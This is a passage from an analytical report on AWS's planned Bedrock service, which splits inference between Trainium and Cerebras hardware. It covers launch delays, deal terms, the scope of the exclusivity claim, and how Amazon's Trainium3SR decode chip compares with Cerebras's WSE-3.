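Only the last row supports LeMagIT's reported judgment, and only for the announcement. Every part of AWS's idea had a precedent, but none of the earlier designs was a large cloud provider's plan to sell inference split between its own chips and another company's. AWS announced its plan four months before AMD and almost nine months before Nvidia.

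The first working public service of this kind ran in Cerebras's own cloud, on AMD hardware. Cerebras calls it only "one of the industry's first production disaggregated inference platforms" to span GPUs and wafers. Gimlet had private deployments running a month earlier.

AWS can still become the first of the largest cloud providers to run such a service. Its claim to be the first cloud provider for Cerebras's split system is less secure. Besides AWS, Talpade lists Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute as partners that already have access to the technology, and any of those three could launch a public service before Bedrock does. For the same reason, the phrase "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock" in Amazon's copy of the press release can apply only to the pairing with Trainium. Cerebras is free to sell split inference with other companies' chips, and was doing so by December.

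## Delivery of the Bedrock service and Amazon's own decode chip

In early December 2026, the split service was not yet available to AWS customers. Cerebras expected it to reach Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027. AWS had already unveiled its own decode chip, which does the same job as the WSE-3.

### From "a couple of months" to 2027

Amazon's press release of 13 March promised a launch "in the next couple of months", meaning about the middle of May. At that point the companies had only a binding term sheet, which fixes the main points of a deal before the full contract. They completed the full agreement in the week of 23 June, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told investors that this agreement "will begin our technical collaboration". If the joint engineering started only then,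 a mid-May launch was never realistic.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | Amazon's press release promises a launch within a couple of months, while Amazon tells Reuters to expect the second half of the year |
| Week of 23 June | The companies complete the full agreement, and Feldman expects "AWS's impact in 2027" |
| 12 August | Cerebras expects general availability on Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027 |
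| 14 November | Cerebras's own cloud runs the split design with AMD's GPUs |
| 17 November | Cerebras names AWS as an early-access partner |
| 1 December | AWS unveils Trainium3SR in limited preview |

The August forecast comes from Cerebras's second earnings call, which Wallstreetcn published in Chinese translation. It seems to be the most recent date either company has given. A launch in that quarter would come seven to eleven months later than promised in the press release, but no more than three months later than Amazon told Reuters. In its August results, reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2026), Cerebras also promised Bedrock "the same 5x throughput benefits". At the time, the fivefold figure was based on modeling of AMD's hardware, so for Trainium3 it was only a forecast.

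There is some reason to trust the new date more than the old one. In the same August call, Cerebras predicted it would deploy the split design with GPUs in the fourth quarter, and it did. But Cerebras controls its own cloud, while the Bedrock launch also depends on AWS's data centers, network and software.

Talpade wrote on 17 November that AWS and three other partners "already have access" to the technology for their deployments, so AWS's engineers can build and test with it. Talpade doesn't say that AWS has a working system, and AWS's early access doesn't mean its customers have access.

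There is no sign that the simpler mode, in which CS-3 systems run both stages, has reached Bedrock either. In March Amazon promised open models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware "later this year". The companies could still meet that deadline in December, but Feldman's forecast of an impact in 2027 makes that unlikely. They haven't published a model list or prices.

AWS customers who want the wafer's speed sooner can buy Cerebras's own cloud service through AWS Marketplace, where Cerebras has offered it since July 2025. They pay through their AWS accounts, but their prompts leave AWS for Cerebras's cloud. That is a drawback for the customers Feldman most wants to reach through Bedrock, who prefer to run AI where they already store their data.

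### What AWS has agreed to buy

In its IPO prospectus, Cerebras describes AWS as the first hyperscaler to deploy Cerebras systems in its own data centers. AWS will install and operate the systems itself, according to MicroVentures, an investment firm that analyzed the filing. OpenAI, Cerebras's largest customer, can either buy hardware for its own data centers or use Cerebras's cloud.

The size of the AWS deal is still unknown. When an analyst asked in June whether it covered tens of megawatts, hundreds or a gigawatt, Feldman declined to answer. OpenAI's deal covers 750 megawatts and is worth more than $20 billion, according to results Cerebras (2026) published the same day.

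Cerebras's backlog gives a rough idea of how much AWS has firmly committed to. In August the company reported $25.4 billion in remaining performance obligations, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Feldman said on the call that none of this came from AWS or any other hyperscaler. Cerebras and AWS had completed their agreement before the quarter ended, so AWS had probably not promised to buy a fixed minimum. It may have agreed on terms and left the orders for later, or it may pay by usage, which accounting rules can exclude from the figure.

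*Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the backlog had grown to $26 billion by the end of September. Revenue of about $0.2 billion that quarter reduced the backlog, so new contracts from all customers came to roughly $0.8 billion, or up to $1.3 billion allowing for rounding. Any firm commitment from AWS was therefore small compared with OpenAI's.

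Wheatley sees the slow growth as a sign that Cerebras's recent cloud deals, including one with Microsoft, are small. But Feldman said on 12 November that Cerebras and Microsoft had signed about a month earlier, after the quarter closed, so the $26 billion can't include that deal. Wheatley's inference is more justified for AWS, which signed in June.

A June statement by Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, also suggests that AWS decides how quickly to buy. He said hardware revenue could change quickly as OpenAI and AWS "make decisions about when and how they prefer to deploy". Hardware revenue fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter from $96.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), so a large shipment to AWS before October is unlikely. Cerebras had expected a decline anyway, because it was keeping most of its new systems for its own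 cloud.

Cerebras also gives major customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms. MicroVentures reports that OpenAI's warrant covers about 33.4 million shares and takes effect in steps as the companies reach performance milestones. Accountants treat such a warrant as a discount and subtract its value from revenue over time. In the third quarter these discounts totaled $36.4 million across all customers, about 15% of what revenue would otherwise have been. The total doesn't show whether AWS received any of these discounts.

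AWS matters to Cerebras even without a large backlog. The prospectus lists AWS, OpenAI, and two organizations in the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the university MBZUAI, as customers whose loss or reduced demand would harm the business. In August, Feldman expected OpenAI's share of revenue to shrink as AWS and other customers grew.

### What "exclusively through Amazon Bedrock" covered

Despite this phrase in Amazon's press release, Cerebras offered split inference elsewhere. Four months later, AMD announced its own pairing with Cerebras, for Cerebras's cloud.

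AWS doesn't have exclusive rights to Cerebras hardware. Microsoft has signed up, and Feldman expects revenue from that deal in the first quarter of 2027, the same quarter as the planned Bedrock launch. Oracle will integrate Cerebras's inference technology and start its service in 2027, according to *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), a report on the November results in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. It isn't clear whether Microsoft or Oracle will run the two stages on separate hardware.

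The phrase most likely describes how AWS will sell the product. Customers will send prompts to Bedrock and pay for the answers, but they won't be able to rent a CS-3 from AWS and run their own software on it. It may also have meant that only Bedrock would combine Trainium with Cerebras.

Even that could change once Amazon starts selling Trainium3 to outside customers, which it plans to do in 2027. Unless the contract forbids it, another data center operator could then buy both machines and pair them the same way. When an analyst asked in June whether he saw such sales as an opportunity for Cerebras, Feldman said he did.

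### How Trainium3SR works

AWS unveiled Trainium3SR on 1 December at re:Invent, its annual conference. Dotson describes it as a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new SRAM-based Amazon chip. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the SRAM chip generates the answer. Dotson also uses the name for the decode side alone, as in "Trainium3 and Trainium3SR together".

This is the same split as in the Cerebras service. Like the WSE-3, the new chip has its memory on the same silicon as its calculating circuits.

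Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, a model for coding and agents that it released the same day. Amazon reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System With Ergo Output Up to 2,200 Tokens* (2026) specifies that the higher figure is for the model's Turbo mode.

The 5.5-fold gain is in generation speed, whereas the fivefold gain that Cerebras claims is in capacity. Amazon hasn't said how many people can use Turbo mode at once on a given amount of hardware.

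Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Xie and colleagues report that each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one shared by all tokens. Three quarters of the model's attention layers attend only to recent text. The chip can discard old keys and values in those layers, so with a very long prompt the KV cache is not much more than a quarter of its usual size. The smaller cache helps on any chip with little memory, including Cerebras's.

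By a rough calculation, Trainium3 alone could serve few users at this speed. With 8-bit weights, reading 55 billion weights 2,200 times per second takes 121 terabytes per second for each user. The largest Trainium3 UltraServer, with 144 chips, reads 706 terabytes per second in total, enough for only five or six users even if the chips lost no time exchanging results. Speculative decoding would raise that number.

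### Comparing it with the WSE-3

Amazon left much of the design undisclosed at launch, including how much memory each chip has. Xie and colleagues call the design an "SRAM-based" system for low-latency decode and promise paying subscribers details that Amazon hasn't released.

The number of dies Trainium3SR needs can be estimated from the WSE-3, which uses half of its silicon for memory. At that density, a single die of the largest printable size would hold about 0.8 GB. Ergo's weights take up 550 GB at 4 bits, so they would fill more than 650 dies. Even if the dies consisted entirely of memory, the weights would fill more than 300. Trainium3SR must therefore connect hundreds of dies, unless Amazon keeps part of the model in Trainium3's HBM during decode.

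On Cerebras hardware, the same weights would fill 13 wafers, not counting space for KV caches. The slightly smaller Kimi K2.6 runs on about 20 CS-3 systems, so Ergo would probably need about 22.

| | Trainium3SR | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Amount not disclosed | 44 GB per wafer |
| Hardware to hold Ergo's weights at 4 bits | Probably hundreds of dies | 13 wafers |
| Reported speed on a model with about a trillion weights | Up to 2,200 tokens/s (Ergo, Amazon's figure) | 981 tokens/s (Kimi K2.6, measured by Artificial Analysis in May) |
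| Status at AWS in early December 2026 | Limited preview | Early access for AWS, Bedrock launch expected in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Use outside AWS | None announced | Cerebras's own cloud and other partners |

Amazon's speed is more than twice Cerebras's, even though Ergo uses more weights per token than Kimi K2.6. But Amazon's figure of 2,200 is a peak that it chose to publish in December, while Cerebras's 981 is an outside measurement from seven months earlier. If Cerebras's newer CS-4 generates tokens about twice as fast as the CS-3, as SemiAnalysis expects, it would close most of the gap. Ergo's weights are open, so Cerebras could run the same model for a direct comparison.

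### Does AWS still need Cerebras?

Trainium3SR lets AWS offer very fast answers without buying from Cerebras. In June, Cerebras expected its gross margin on hardware to return to the low 30% range, which means customers pay about 1.5 times what a system costs to make. At a 60% margin, the company's long-term target for the whole business, they would pay 2.5 times the cost. AWS avoids that markup by using an Amazon chip, but Amazon has to pay to develop it.

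The engineering should also be easier, because Amazon controls the software on both sides and doesn't have to reconcile two companies' cache formats. The order of events is consistent with this, since AWS announced the Cerebras service almost nine months before Trainium3SR, but the Amazon system reached selected customers first.

AWS appears not to have made a large purchase commitment, which makes it easier for it to switch. It could launch the Cerebras service as promised and then order few systems.

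AWS signed the full agreement with Cerebras in June, when its own chip must already have been far along. Xie and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis described the system to subscribers in early October, and AWS still had early access to Cerebras's technology in November. Amazon evidently saw a use for both, at least for a while. Supply is one likely reason. Dotson reports that AWS will add Trainium3SR capacity over the next few months, so there may not be enough for everyone who wants fast answers in 2027.

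Another reason is that Cerebras already serves models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, and would bring that experience to other companies' models on Bedrock. Amazon has published a Trainium3SR result for only one model, Ergo.

A cloud as large as AWS can also make good use of several kinds of hardware. Cerebras executives said in June that a split system is most valuable to a hyperscaler, because a hyperscaler can send the system requests that fit its mix of prefill and decode machines and route the rest elsewhere. That was an argument for selling to AWS, but it applies equally to Amazon's own decode chip.

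AWS's agreement with Qualcomm fits the view that AWS wants several suppliers. *Qualcomm et Amazon veulent déjà réinventer les data centers de l'intelligence artificielle* (Boero, 2026) reports that the companies announced in September that they plan to develop custom AI inference chips for AWS data centers. Amazon is therefore still willing to use outside designers, but the agreement could also give Cerebras another competitor at AWS.

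Neither company seems to have explained publicly what Trainium3SR means for the Cerebras service. Amazon will probably keep its own models, Ergo and Nova, on its own chips where it can, even though it promised in March to run Nova on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras has a better chance of serving open models from other companies, and customers who would otherwise wait for Trainium3SR capacity. How long that chance lasts depends on how quickly Amazon can build its chip in volume and get other companies' models running on it.
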